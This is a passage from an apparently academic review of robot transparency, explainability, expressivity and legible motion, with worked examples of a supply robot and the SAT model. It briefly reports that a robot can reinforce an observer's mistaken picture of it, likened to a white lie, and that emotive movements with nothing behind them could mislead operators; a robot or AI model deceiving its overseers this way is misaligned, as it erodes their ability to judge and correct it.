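The robot now searches for corrections that would remove the gap. It tries single corrections to the operator's model first, then pairs, and so on, and after each it checks whether the ford has become the cheapest route. Telling the operator about the camera, the gate or the flood would not help, because the bridge would still seem open. Telling them that the bridge is closed works at once. The operator, who believes that the quarry gate is locked, now also sees the ford as the only way across. In the corrected model,

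C(plan, corrected model) = C*(corrected model) = 35 minutes

so the robot sends one fact, "the bridge is closed", and stops. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. Sending all four differences would also justify the plan, but the operator would have to read about a camera that has nothing to do with the route.

A minimal explanation can stop justifying the robot's plan once the operator learns more. If a colleague later tells the operator that the quarry gate is open, the quarry road will seem five minutes quicker than the ford, and the robot's choice will look wrong again. The robot could prevent this by mentioning both the closed bridge and the flood at the start. This longer version is a minimally monotonic explanation, the shortest one that no further correction from the robot's model can overturn.

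In Chakraborti and colleagues' example, Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this may think the tucking is unnecessary, leave it out, and topple the robot. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), still defines an explanation as an update to the human's model that makes the robot's best plan the best in that model too.

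### What the method assumes

The robot needs to know what the operator believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it already has the operator's model, in the same format as its own, but acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn this model. They also assume that people plan as well as the robot does, so that someone who hears about the bridge will immediately see that the ford is best. This second assumption is reasonable with three routes but not with 30.

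The search can also be slow. In a set of block-stacking problems, finding a minimal explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. Approximate methods can be quicker, but a robot at a fork might still have to send whatever reason it can find in time. The method is better suited to planning a river crossing before departure.

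The most serious problem for an operator is that reconciliation only moves the human's model towards the robot's, so if the robot has the facts wrong, even a perfect explanation will mislead. Suppose that army engineers reopened the bridge at noon and the robot missed the announcement. It will still report the closure, and its plan will make sense to an operator who accepts the report. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the human could instead dispute the explanation and correct the robot. The explanation is still useful then, because it shows the operator which belief to check. This is a good reason to include the belief's source and age, as in "bridge closed, according to the 7 a.m. bulletin".

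An operator may also want to ask about a particular alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that turns the operator's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the operator asks why the robot isn't using the quarry road, the software can try to make a plan that uses it, and the operator can see what goes wrong. The method doesn't require the robot to infer which belief prompted the question.

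Even when the robot knows the operator's model, several minimal explanations may exist. If both the bridge and the only road leading to it are closed, either fact is enough of an explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value such theoretically equivalent explanations differently, so the robot can't pick the best one just by counting facts. An operator who could send someone to clear the road would rather hear about the road.

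### How people responded to the explanations

In a second paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation with people. Their scenario resembles the closed-bridge example. A robot searches a building after a disaster, while its commander waits outside with a map made before the rubble fell.

In one experiment, participants played the robot and marked up the commander's map to justify 12 plans. The 12 people who could give as much information as they liked mostly reported every difference between their map and the commander's. The ten who were asked to be brief mostly gave minimal explanations. Participants tended to agree that map corrections were necessary but were less sure they were enough, and many added notes in their own words. Some compared the cost of the plan with the cost of an alternative,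 which the listener would have to work out if given only a list of corrections.

In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each plan was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they asked for. Those who asked for explanations chose correctly in the great majority of cases, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

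These results show that people can understand explanations of this kind. They don't show how much the explanations helped, because the reported figures cover only decisions that people made after receiving one. They also can't show whether an explanation helps a commander catch a bad plan, because the set contained no plans that could not work, even though the experimenters threatened a penalty of 400 points for approving one. For the same reason, the rise in trust is little evidence about calibration.

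The experiment also measured how much worse a robot's plans become when it avoids explanations by choosing a plan that already looks sensible to the human, which Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable planning. On average, the robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to justify them. Explicable plans needed no facts but had a cost of 16, and a compromise needed one fact and had a cost of 8.5. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their own map, probably because checking a route is hard work and a wrong answer was expensive. The supply robot cannot avoid explaining by taking the route its operator expects, because the bridge is out and that route no longer exists.

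### Expressivity

Besides explaining a route with words or maps, a robot can use its body to show what is going on inside it. Kim Baraka and Manuela Veloso, who fitted a mobile robot with lights, use "expression" to mean "externalizing hidden information of an agent" (quoted by Wallkötter and colleagues). A robot is expressive in this sense if its lamp glows amber while it waits for help, or if it turns its camera towards a door before driving through it.

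A robot's failures need this kind of expression because they are often hard to interpret. If an arm reaches for a cup, grips it and stops, the cup may be too heavy, or the software may have crashed. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. They start from the movement the hand would make if the task were possible, then move the rest of the arm in that direction instead. When the cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps its grip and raises its elbow, much as a person strains at a heavy suitcase.

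Kwon and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem. Let x_f be the position where the hand gets stuck and x_d the position it should have reached. For the base, shoulder and elbow, the software compares each part's displacement with the one that the hand should have made, and looks for the movement that minimises

Σ d(displacement of body part, x_d − x_f)

plus a penalty for jerkiness, while the hand stays at x_f. The function d is low when a part moves a long way in the right direction. Two more obvious methods worked badly. When the software copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down, which did not look like lifting. When it copied how each part would have moved in a successful push, the robot swung to the left.

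In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, participants preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and three attempts rather than one. In the main study, 120 online participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements. The others saw the existing method, in which the robot repeats the failed action, with the same timing and number of repetitions as the new movements. Participants then ranked four possible goals for the robot and five possible causes of its failure.

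The right goal was picked by 95 per cent of those who saw the new movements, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The benefit was greatest for pushing tasks, because reaching for a cup already suggests lifting it, while touching a shelf gives little indication of the goal. The true cause was harder to recognise. Its average rank among five possible causes improved from 3.02 to 1.98, though one of the other four, that the robot wasn't strong enough, was also a fair reading of the movement.

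Participants later compared the two kinds of movement directly. They rated the robot that used the new movements as more trustworthy and a better teammate, even though both robots had failed at the same task. People may have preferred it because it was clear about its limits, which would be reasonable, or simply because they liked its apparent effort, and the ratings can't show which.

The method covers only cases in which the hand can't reach its target. Kwon and colleagues point out that it can't express a failed grasp or a perception problem, so it wouldn't help with tall grass that looks like a wall. The robot must also have detected that it is stuck, and somebody must be able to see it. A person beside the supply robot could watch it strain against a fallen branch, but an operator three kilometres away, looking through the robot's outward-facing camera, would see only the branch and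 perhaps a shaking picture.

### Expression with nothing behind it

Roboticists also use expressive movement to make robots more engaging. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, describe a robotic desk lamp that they built at Apple, with a six-jointed arm, a light and a projector. They give each movement a functional value F, for reaching its goal, and an expressive value E, for conveying intention, attention, attitude or emotion. The aim is to maximise

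F + γE

where γ sets how much expression matters. With γ at zero, the lamp takes a direct path to its goal. With a higher γ, it might look at a book before moving towards it, or tilt its head as if curious.

Hu and colleagues showed 21 people from their own organisation videos of the lamp doing six tasks in both an expressive and a purely functional style. They rated the lamp from 0 to 100 on qualities such as intelligence, engagement and human-likeness. The expressive version averaged 56 and the functional one 29. The advantage was weaker in practical tasks such as lighting a photograph. In those tasks, the two versions did not differ significantly in perceived intelligence, engagement or people's willingness to interact with them.

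In one of the practical tasks, the lamp fails because the user asks it to reach a note that is too far away. The functional lamp stretches, stops and reports the error aloud. The expressive lamp hesitates, strains, looks back at the user and shakes its head before it speaks. One participant warned that such movements might be fine the first time, but that people would grow impatient with the delay. Another thought that even the functional lamp "seemed to struggle", so a plain movement can also convey some difficulty.

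None of the rating scales measured whether people understood the lamp correctly, so the study is evidence of how much people like expressive robots, not of how well they can supervise them. The lamp's glance towards the book does reveal where it will go next. But when the lamp hangs its head during a sad conversation, it has no sadness to externalise, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that robots do not experience emotions as humans do. The movement is expressive in the everyday sense but does not meet Baraka and Veloso's definition. Movements like this could mislead an operator, so if a designer made the supply robot move briskly to look confident, it should do so only when its confidence is high.

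One signal can fall under all three terms. An amber lamp is expressive because it is on the robot's body, it contributes to transparency if the operator can see it in time, and it helps explain the robot's behaviour if the operator knows that amber means "path blocked". The table gives the typical use of each term.

| Term | What the robot reveals | By what means | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
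| Transparency | Its current state, reasons and expected outcomes | Mainly displays, messages and speech | During the task, early enough to act on | The operator |
| Explainability | How or why it behaves as it does, including facts that the person lacks | Text, speech, maps and diagrams | Before a plan starts, on request, or in a debriefing | The operator, a developer or an investigator |
| Expressivity | Hidden information such as an intention or a limitation | Lights, gaze, posture and movement | While it acts, or when it gets stuck | Anyone who can see it, including bystanders |

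## What makes a robot predictable, and why can predictable movement be hard to read?

People can often tell what a robot will do next by watching it move, even if its designer added no lights or gestures. Roboticists call such a robot predictable, but they use the word in two senses. In one, people can foresee the robot's next actions well enough to plan their own. In the other, the robot moves as an observer who already knows its goal would expect. A robot that is predictable in the second sense can still be hard to read, because observers who don't know its goal may be unable to infer it until the robot arrives.

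### Predictable enough to rely on

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) use a version of the first sense in *Coactive Design*, which proposes a method for designing robots that work jointly with people. They think designers pay too little attention to how robots and people depend on each other. Some of these dependencies are "hard", as when a robot cannot open a door and needs someone to do it. Others are "soft", where help is optional but useful, such as a remark that it has started to rain. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependencies.

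To support these relationships, a system needs observability, directability and predictability. Chen and colleagues also list the first two. Predictability means that each party can anticipate the others' actions well enough to rely on them when planning its own. All three requirements apply to both the operator and the robot. Each makes its relevant status and knowledge visible, can direct the other, and takes the other's likely actions into account.

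An earlier chapter, *How to make automated systems team players*, required only observability and directability, and included the agents' next actions among the things users should see. Treating predictability separately seems right because it doesn't always need a display. Johnson and colleagues note that it can rest on an advance agreement. If the supply robot always waits 30 seconds for an answer before it leaves an approved route, its operator can plan around the wait without checking a display.

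The method's main tool is a table in which the designer lists the subtasks and what each one requires, then uses colours to mark how well each party could perform it or support the other. For the supply robot, "recognise obstacles" would be yellow in the robot's column, because it sometimes misjudges tall grass. It would also be yellow in the operator's column, because a person who looked at the picture could make recognition more reliable. To use that help, the designer must ensure that the operator can see the picture, knows how long the robot will wait, and can send an answer. Johnson and colleagues warn against simply maximising all three properties, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

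Johnson and colleagues also discuss a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a science team worked with a robot in the desert but could not watch it directly. The scientists were often unsure why the robot made certain decisions. Johnson and colleagues treat this as a problem of predictability, though it could equally be a problem of not knowing the robot's reasons. The two problems are closely related, because someone who knows why a robot turned right can usually predict what it will do at the next fork.

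For simplicity, Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" both for matching expectations and for letting people infer a goal from an action. Using one word for both does little harm in a design checklist, but it hides a conflict between the two.

### From goal to path, and from path to goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. The observer reasons from goal to path in the first case and from path to goal in the second. Similarly, people write more clearly on a form than in a diary, so a diary in careful capitals would be very legible but unexpected.

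Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics in full. They assume that people expect an agent to act efficiently, and they represent this expectation by a cost C for every path. In the simplest case, the cost is the path's length. The probability that an observer who knows the goal gives to a path is then

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

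The cheapest path is the most predictable, and costlier ones become exponentially less probable without being impossible.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to work backwards, which Bayes' rule allows:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The other term depends on every way in which the robot might finish its journey. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate all of these by the cheapest one:

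P(path so far | goal) ≈ exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal]) / exp(−cheapest cost from the start to the goal)

For each possible goal, the observer in effect works out how much of a detour the robot would have made if it were heading there, and judges goals with smaller detours to be more probable.

Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) and is going to (1,4), on the right, but an observer thinks it equally likely to be going to (−1,4), on the left. Both goals are 4.12 units from the start, and the distance the robot has already covered is the same whichever goal it has. Only the remaining distance to each goal can therefore affect the observer's judgment of where the robot is going.

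Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5,2), the robot is 2.06 from the right-hand goal and 2.50 from the left-hand one. The observer therefore gives the right-hand goal a probability of

exp(−2.06) / [exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)] ≈ 0.61

This is not much better than tossing a coin. Now let the robot go through (1.5,2) instead, and turn back towards its goal from there. At that point it is still 2.06 from the right-hand goal but 3.20 from the left-hand one:

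exp(−2.06) / [exp(−2.06) + exp(−3.20)] ≈ 0.76

The bent path is 4.56 units long, about 11 per cent longer than the straight one. An observer who knows the goal considers it only 65 per cent as probable as the straight path. It is therefore more legible and less predictable. (The exact percentages depend on the unit of length. Measuring the same paths in smaller units makes every detour cost more, which amounts to assuming an observer who expects stricter efficiency.)

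For a whole journey lasting from time 0 to T, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal, giving more weight to early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t

Early moments should count more because the goal is obvious once the robot has reached it. A rough version of the score uses the probabilities at three moments, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, the probabilities are 54, 61 and 73 per cent, giving a weighted average of 59. On the bent path, if the robot reaches the bend halfway through, they are 61, 76 and 81 per cent, giving a weighted average of 69.

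To find a legible path, the software starts with the most predictable one and repeatedly makes small changes that raise its legibility score. The path gradually bulges away from the other goal. Animators similarly exaggerate movements to make intentions clear, but Dragan and Srinivasa never programmed exaggeration into the software.

### What people saw

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Depending on the group, the character was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was out of frame so that viewers could not see their gaze. Each character had a direct path to the target and one that bent away from the other object.

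Participants who knew the goal imagined and drew the path they expected, watched the videos, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched. They rated the direct path 0.8 points higher on average. The other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored higher the earlier they gave it. Scores averaged 6.75 for the bent paths and 5.73 for the direct ones. Guessing at random moments would have given 2.5.

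Both effects were small, and the first varied between the dot, the human and HERB. For the dot, people clearly expected the direct path more than the bent one. Dragan and Srinivasa report the same for the human, but the printed significance value of 0.28 supports this only if it is a misprint. For HERB, people found the bent path at least as predictable as the direct one.

To find out why, they asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and all five described different movements. One thought its large hand would need to avoid the other object, another that it would be more careful than a person, and a third that it was too stiff to reach directly. The remaining two expected it to grasp from above or to push against the other object. The formula predicts what an observer will expect only if its cost function matches the one the observer has in mind, and these observers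 all had different ones. A robot that moves in a way its programmer considers efficient may therefore surprise almost everyone. The same error would affect legibility, since an observer who already expects HERB to swing wide will learn little about its goal from a wide swing.

### When exaggeration stops helping

A more basic fault of the formula is that the cost so far cancels out, so an absurd path does not count against the robot as long as it would be even more absurd for the other goal. In the worked example, every further push to the right makes the right-hand goal more probable. A path through (3,2) is 56 per cent longer than the direct one, yet it raises that probability to 84 per cent. A real observer would probably start to think the robot was broken.

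Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the software improve legibility only while the path's cost stays below a limit, β. They call the permitted paths a trust region. To find a suitable limit, they made seven paths for the dot, from the direct one to one with a limit of 320, and collected usable answers from 297 people. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then stopped rising. They had expected it to fall after that, but it didn't fall significantly. With the largest limit, however, people tended to answer either almost at once or at the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing.

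In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of the direct path, the path with a limit of 40, or the path with a limit of 320. Those who saw the path with a limit of 40 were most often right about which object the robot was heading for, and were the most confident. Those who saw the most exaggerated path, with a limit of 320, believed much more strongly than the others that the robot was going to neither object. The limit of 40 applies to one simple scene, and a new limit would have to be found for others. More recent methods generate movements with learned models, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) concerns how to control how much intent these movements express.

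Limiting the robot's movement prevents problems but doesn't correct the model of the observer. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) correct the model by adding the hypothesis that the robot is doing something the observer doesn't know about. Every path has the same small probability under this hypothesis, so the hypothesis becomes more probable when the known goals explain the robot's path badly.

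The worked example shows the effect. Suppose a perfectly efficient path counts as 1 in favour of a goal, and "something else" always counts as 0.1. The 0.1 is invented, but any small number gives a similar result.

| Halfway point | Extra length | Right-hand goal, if there are only two goals | Right-hand goal, if "something else" is possible | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5,2) | 0% | 61% | 57% | 6% |
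| (1.5,2) | 11% | 76% | 68% | 11% |
| (3,2) | 56% | 84% | 45% | 46% |

The moderate bend still helps, but the large one is now worse than no bend at all.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with maps of an office robot that could not move backwards or revisit a square. They told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, or might have another task, and they drew a plant and a bin on the map. One group saw an unexpected path that had already made the mail unreachable, leaving coffee as the only named goal. Of the 30 people whose answers counted, 27 said the robot was going for neither. The other group saw an expected path to the coffee, and 28 of 31 identified the goal.

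This is strong evidence that a path can be logically unambiguous and still unreadable. No group saw the unexpected path without the plant and the bin, so the result doesn't show that those objects caused the difficulty. The participants' suspicion was still reasonable, because real rooms and tracks usually contain more than two possible goals.

### Crowded goals, obstacles and the observer's position

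Even an observer who considers only the real goals may learn little from movement when there are many of them. Suppose the worked example has a third goal at (0,4), between the other two, and the robot is heading there. Halfway along the straight path, the observer gives the middle goal a probability of 36 per cent, barely better than a one-in-three guess. Bending the path makes the goal less clear, because a bend to either side suggests the goal on that side. As Dragan and Srinivasa note, the most legible path to the middle goal is the predictable one.

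When Dragan and Srinivasa included an obstacle in the cost function, their software moved the robot's path closer to the obstacle to make the goal clearer. For a heavy robot, a designer would have to set a firm limit on how close the path could come, particularly if the obstacle were a person.

Most of the evidence so far comes from videos and diagrams of uncluttered scenes. *Through the Clutter* (2024) describes an in-person study with a real robot arm, designed to test whether clutter affects legibility. It also cites Wallkötter and colleagues' comparison of ten methods for producing legible motion. A method by Bodden and colleagues performed best, so Dragan's formula may not be the best option.

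Legibility also depends on where the observer is. In the worked example, someone standing far off to the right, in line with the two goals, would see one directly behind the other. From there, a bend to the right is only movement towards the viewer and hardly helps to tell the goals apart. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that accounts for this by projecting the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view before calculating legibility. For an operator three kilometres away, the field of view is a map on a screen, where a one-metre bend may move the robot's marker by less than a pixel.

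### The same words in planning

Researchers who study the planning of whole tasks rather than single movements have made similar distinctions in different words. In *Explicability?*, a taxonomy that appeared at a planning conference in 2019, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) complain that papers on "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" planning overlap and sometimes conflict. They sort the terms by what the observer already knows and what remains ambiguous.

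| Term in the taxonomy | Does the observer know the goal? | What the robot's behaviour does | Nearest term in Dragan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Yes | Stays close to the plan that the observer expects | Predictability |
| Predictability | Yes | Leaves few ways in which the plan could continue | None |
| Legibility | No | Leaves few goals that the robot could have | Legibility |

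Explicability, the property behind the explicable plans that the model reconciliation researchers tested, doesn't guarantee predictability in the taxonomy's sense. If two tracks to the field post are equally short, the operator will find either choice sensible but can't say in advance which one the robot will take. A robot's movement can also be predictable without being explicable. If the robot drives past the post and enters a one-way loop that leads back to it, nobody would have expected this, but once it is in the loop there is only one way to continue.

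The taxonomy defines explicability in almost the same way that Dragan and colleagues define predictability, but it lists their paper under predictability and legibility. It also gives "transparency" as another name for legibility, because some planning researchers call a plan transparent when it reveals the goal. That is much narrower than the meanings of transparency in research on operators. Two papers that use "predictable" may therefore be measuring different things, so each needs to define the word.

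Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can be explicable or predictable even if the observer is wrong about the robot's goal. Sreedharan and colleagues add that a robot can reinforce an observer's mistaken picture of it by sticking to behaviour that fits that picture, which they compare to a white lie. So an operator who finds nothing surprising in a robot's route has some evidence that all is well, but not proof that they understand the robot.

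### Operators who set the goal and co-workers who did not

A person at a workbench who sees a robot arm start to move may not know which of two tools it will pick up. The motion needs to be legible so that they can tell which one in time to keep their hand away from it. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance and fluency in a physical collaboration task. According to *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020), people in a collaboration study that used Dragan's model worked more fluidly with legible motion than with predictable motion.

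The supply robot's operator chose the field post as its destination, so they gain little from a path that makes the destination obvious. They mainly need predictability in Johnson and colleagues' sense, so that they know whether the robot will still be safe if they attend to another one for a minute. When past behaviour is not enough to judge this, the display can help by showing projections (Level 3 of the SAT model). Predictability in Dragan's sense is also useful, because if the robot normally takes the expected route, any departure suggests that something has changed. Exaggerated paths make this cue less reliable. An operator who knows the goal sees an 11 per cent detour with no obstacle to explain it, and may well stop the robot. If the bend is meant to help people on the track, the robot should tell its operator so in advance.

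This division is not fixed, because operators don't set every goal. At the fork, the robot chose the right-hand track by itself, and an operator who has just taken over from a colleague may not know the destination. In both cases, the operator is in the same position as the co-worker, although a message on the screen will usually help them more than a bend in the path.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) covers a case between the two, in which people supervise a robot and correct it. It cites earlier findings that legible motion can make people's feedback more informative and increase their trust and comfort, but notes that researchers have hardly explored how legibility affects the quality of people's corrections. The study looks at both legibility and competency, meaning how well the robot has performed in the past.

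The two probably need studying together, because a good record makes movement less informative. Suppose an operator tells the robot in the worked example to go to the right-hand goal, and it heads for the left-hand one by mistake. If the operator was 95 per cent sure that the robot had understood, then by Bayes' rule the probability of the left-hand goal is only 8 per cent when the robot is halfway along a straight path to it. With a bend to the left as large as the earlier one to the right, the probability is 14 per cent. That bend makes the mistaken goal as clear as movement reasonably can, but the operator still has little reason to intervene. A label reading "going to left-hand goal" would reveal the mistake before the robot moved.

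## What are the three levels of the SAT model, and how do they work?

Chen and colleagues wrote their 2014 report at the US Army Research Laboratory to guide decisions about what operators of military robots should see. Their SAT model sorts information about an agent into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and intends to do, Level 2 covers its reasons, and Level 3 covers what it expects to happen. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), who are critics of the model, write in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, which concerns nuclear plants, that it has dominated human factors research on transparency for more than five years.

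### The model's sources

Besides Endsley's theory, Chen and colleagues drew on an account of how rational agents choose their actions and a list of what people need to know about a machine to trust it appropriately.

The account of rational agents is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff set out in 1995. Beliefs are the information an agent has about the world, whether or not it is correct. Desires are the goals it might pursue, and intentions are the desires it has committed to achieving. As Bhaskara describes the process, the agent updates its beliefs from its sensors, messages and its own inferences, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. A belief can be a single number in a robot's software, so these terms do not imply that the robot has a mind.

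Suppose the supply robot is following route A when it calculates that the long hill ahead would overheat its motors. This is now one of its beliefs. Its desires include arriving on time and protecting its motors, but it can't do both on this hill, so it forms the intention to take route B. If the switch is a mistake, the framework helps to locate the fault. The belief may be false because a temperature sensor is reading too high. Or the belief may be true but the robot's priorities wrong, because the medics at the field post would rather lose a motor than wait. A display that shows only "route B" reveals the intention but doesn't let the operator tell which fault occurred.

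Chen and colleagues mention the BDI framework without explaining how it fits their levels. Intentions and the current goal most naturally fit Level 1, and the beliefs and competing desires behind them fit Level 2. Level 3 has no obvious counterpart, except perhaps the agent's beliefs about the future.

The list of what people need to know comes from Lee and See, who identified three bases for trust in a machine: purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built the machine to do. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the task. Performance is how reliably it does the job. Chen and colleagues give the example of an unmanned vehicle, whose operator should know that it is looking for threats along a route, whether it only watches an area or can identify threats within a certain distance, and on which terrain it tends to be unreliable. In 2012, Lee proposed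 showing operators all "three Ps" and their history, in a form simple enough not to overload them.

Chen and colleagues put all three Ps in Level 1. They also narrow purpose to the agent's current goal. An operator can know that the robot's goal is to reach the field post without knowing that its designers built it for gravel and never tested it on clay. Lyons suggests that training could cover what a robot was designed to do.

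### What goes into each level

Level 1 contains the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For a vehicle, this includes its fuel, speed, health, progress and planned route. Level 1 therefore covers actions the robot plans to take, such as "turning onto route B in 40 metres", while the predicted outcomes of those actions, such as "arriving six minutes late", belong to Level 3.

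Level 2 contains the agent's reasoning, including the constraints and affordances it considered. A constraint might be a steep hill or a no-fly zone, and an affordance is a helpful condition, such as a clear line of sight. Chen and colleagues also list risks, limited resources and trade-offs between alternatives, and they want the agent to report any relevant information it lacks. In their example, a robot that has to cross an area under threat needs information about where it could shelter from enemy fire, and should notify the operator if it doesn't have it.

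Level 3 contains predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these predictions. It also covers the agent's limitations, such as how often it makes errors. Calculating the predictions in advance can save some mental work for the operator, who would otherwise have to make them.

The SAT levels are easy to confuse with Endsley's because of their numbering. Endsley's levels describe what the operator perceives, comprehends and projects, while the SAT levels describe what the interface provides. An operator who knows that the motors run hot on hills may comprehend the switch to route B from Level 1 information alone, while another may misunderstand the full Level 2 explanation. The SAT levels are also narrower, because they concern only the agent. If the robot's sensors haven't detected someone walking on route B, no SAT level will include that person,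 although the operator's awareness of the situation should.

An SAT level can also support Endsley levels other than the one with the same number. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a simulated robotic mule, the Autonomous Squad Member. Its display already showed information from Levels 1 and 2. When the experimenters added predictions, participants got better at explaining the robot's reasons as well as at predicting its future state. Perhaps knowing that a plan will save fuel makes it easier to see why the robot chose it.

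### What the operator can judge with each combination

When the supply robot switches to route B, its Level 1 message is "switching to route B", its Level 2 message is "route A would overheat the motors", and its Level 3 message is "arriving 6 minutes late with 18% battery, give or take 5; 85% chance of success". The numbers are invented.

| Levels shown | What the operator can judge | What the operator cannot judge |
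|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether route B is open to robots today, and whether anyone on it needs a warning | Whether the robot had a good reason, or will arrive |
| 1 and 2 | Whether the motors are really at risk, and whether that matters more than a delay | Whether route B will work out any better |
| 1 and 3 | Whether a late arrival and an 85% chance are acceptable | Whether the robot is wrong about route A |
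| 1, 2 and 3 | Whether to accept the plan, and which belief to check first | Whether something that the robot has not sensed will spoil the plan |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say that an interface may not need all three SAT levels. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (Levels 1 and 3). This is plausible when the operator knows in advance what result is good enough. If the post can wait ten minutes and the operator will accept any chance of success above 80 per cent, they can approve route B in a few seconds without reading about the motors.

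The shortcut works less well when the operator is thinking of overruling the robot. Suppose route A would have a 40 per cent chance of success if the robot is right about the motors, and 97 per cent if its temperature reading is wrong. Let p be the probability, in the operator's opinion, that the reading is wrong. Route A is then the better choice only if

0.97p + 0.40(1 − p) > 0.85

which requires p to be more than about 0.79. An operator with no special knowledge should therefore leave the robot alone. But an operator who heard this morning that the sensor reads 15 degrees too high might put p at 0.9, which gives route A a 91 per cent chance. That operator needs the Level 2 message, because without it they have no idea that the sensor matters.

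Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested the shortcut of showing operators predictions without reasons. The experiments in Bhaskara's review typically added each kind of information to the previous one, so participants who saw predictions also saw reasons. A test would need a display that leaves the reasons out and operators who are short of time.

Leaving out Level 1 makes much less sense. An operator who reads only "route A would overheat the motors" and "arriving 6 minutes late" has to guess what the robot is going to do. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call the three levels independent, but Level 2 gives the reasons for an action and Level 3 predicts its outcome, so both are harder to understand without Level 1 than without each other.

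The figures in Level 3 need as much care as the choice of levels. If the robot must keep 15 per cent of its battery in reserve, a forecast of "18%, give or take 5" includes values as low as 13, a risk that "18%" alone wouldn't show. The size of that risk depends on what "give or take" means. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of ending below the reserve is about 27 per cent when 5 points is one standard deviation, and about 12 per cent when the range is meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. "Success" is also vague until the designer specifies whether a delivery that arrives 20 minutes late counts. The operator can't check the 85 per cent forecast of success on a single journey, since it would take many such forecasts to show whether the robot succeeds about 85 times in 100.

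### The 2018 revision

The original model treats transparency as a one-way flow of information from the agent to the operator. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues thought this was inadequate for agents that were turning from tools into teammates. Their Dynamic SAT model keeps the three kinds of information, which they call goals and actions, reasoning, and projections. It adds an account of how changes in one kind affect the others, and a channel from the human back to the agent.

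They explain the changes with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. When it chooses to go to the tree first, it considers the constraints on that journey and predicts that it will reach the tree but not the sign. An obstruction on the way changes its prediction. After reaching the tree, it uses what it learned about the obstruction to plan a different route to the sign. On that route it gets stuck in a mud puddle, notices that its situation no longer matches its prediction, and adopts the new goal of getting out. The new goal brings new constraints and predictions.

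A change at one level may therefore make the messages at the other two obsolete. If the supply robot switches to route B but its screen still shows the arrival time for route A, the messages are misleading together, even though each was true when it appeared. The interface has to update them together or show how old each one is.

The return channel lets the operator change the plan, question the reasons or correct the predictions. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an agent that reports that it planned around constraints x, y and z. The operator knows from an intelligence report that z is unimportant and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the agent's explanation, the operator might never have realised that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

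The same could happen on the way to the field post. The robot predicts that its motors will overheat because its software is still using a load of 60 kilograms, but a medic unloaded half the supplies at a checkpoint. If the operator enters the new weight, the robot can recalculate, return to route A, and predict that it will arrive on time. Correcting this one belief at Level 2 changes the action at Level 1 and the forecast at Level 3.

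Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues want the human's goals, reasoning and predictions to be as visible to the agent as the agent's are to the human. They argue that an agent can't make the best plan without understanding the human's intentions and limits. They also want both sides to know who is responsible for which tasks, a kind of information they take from Lyons's teamwork model.

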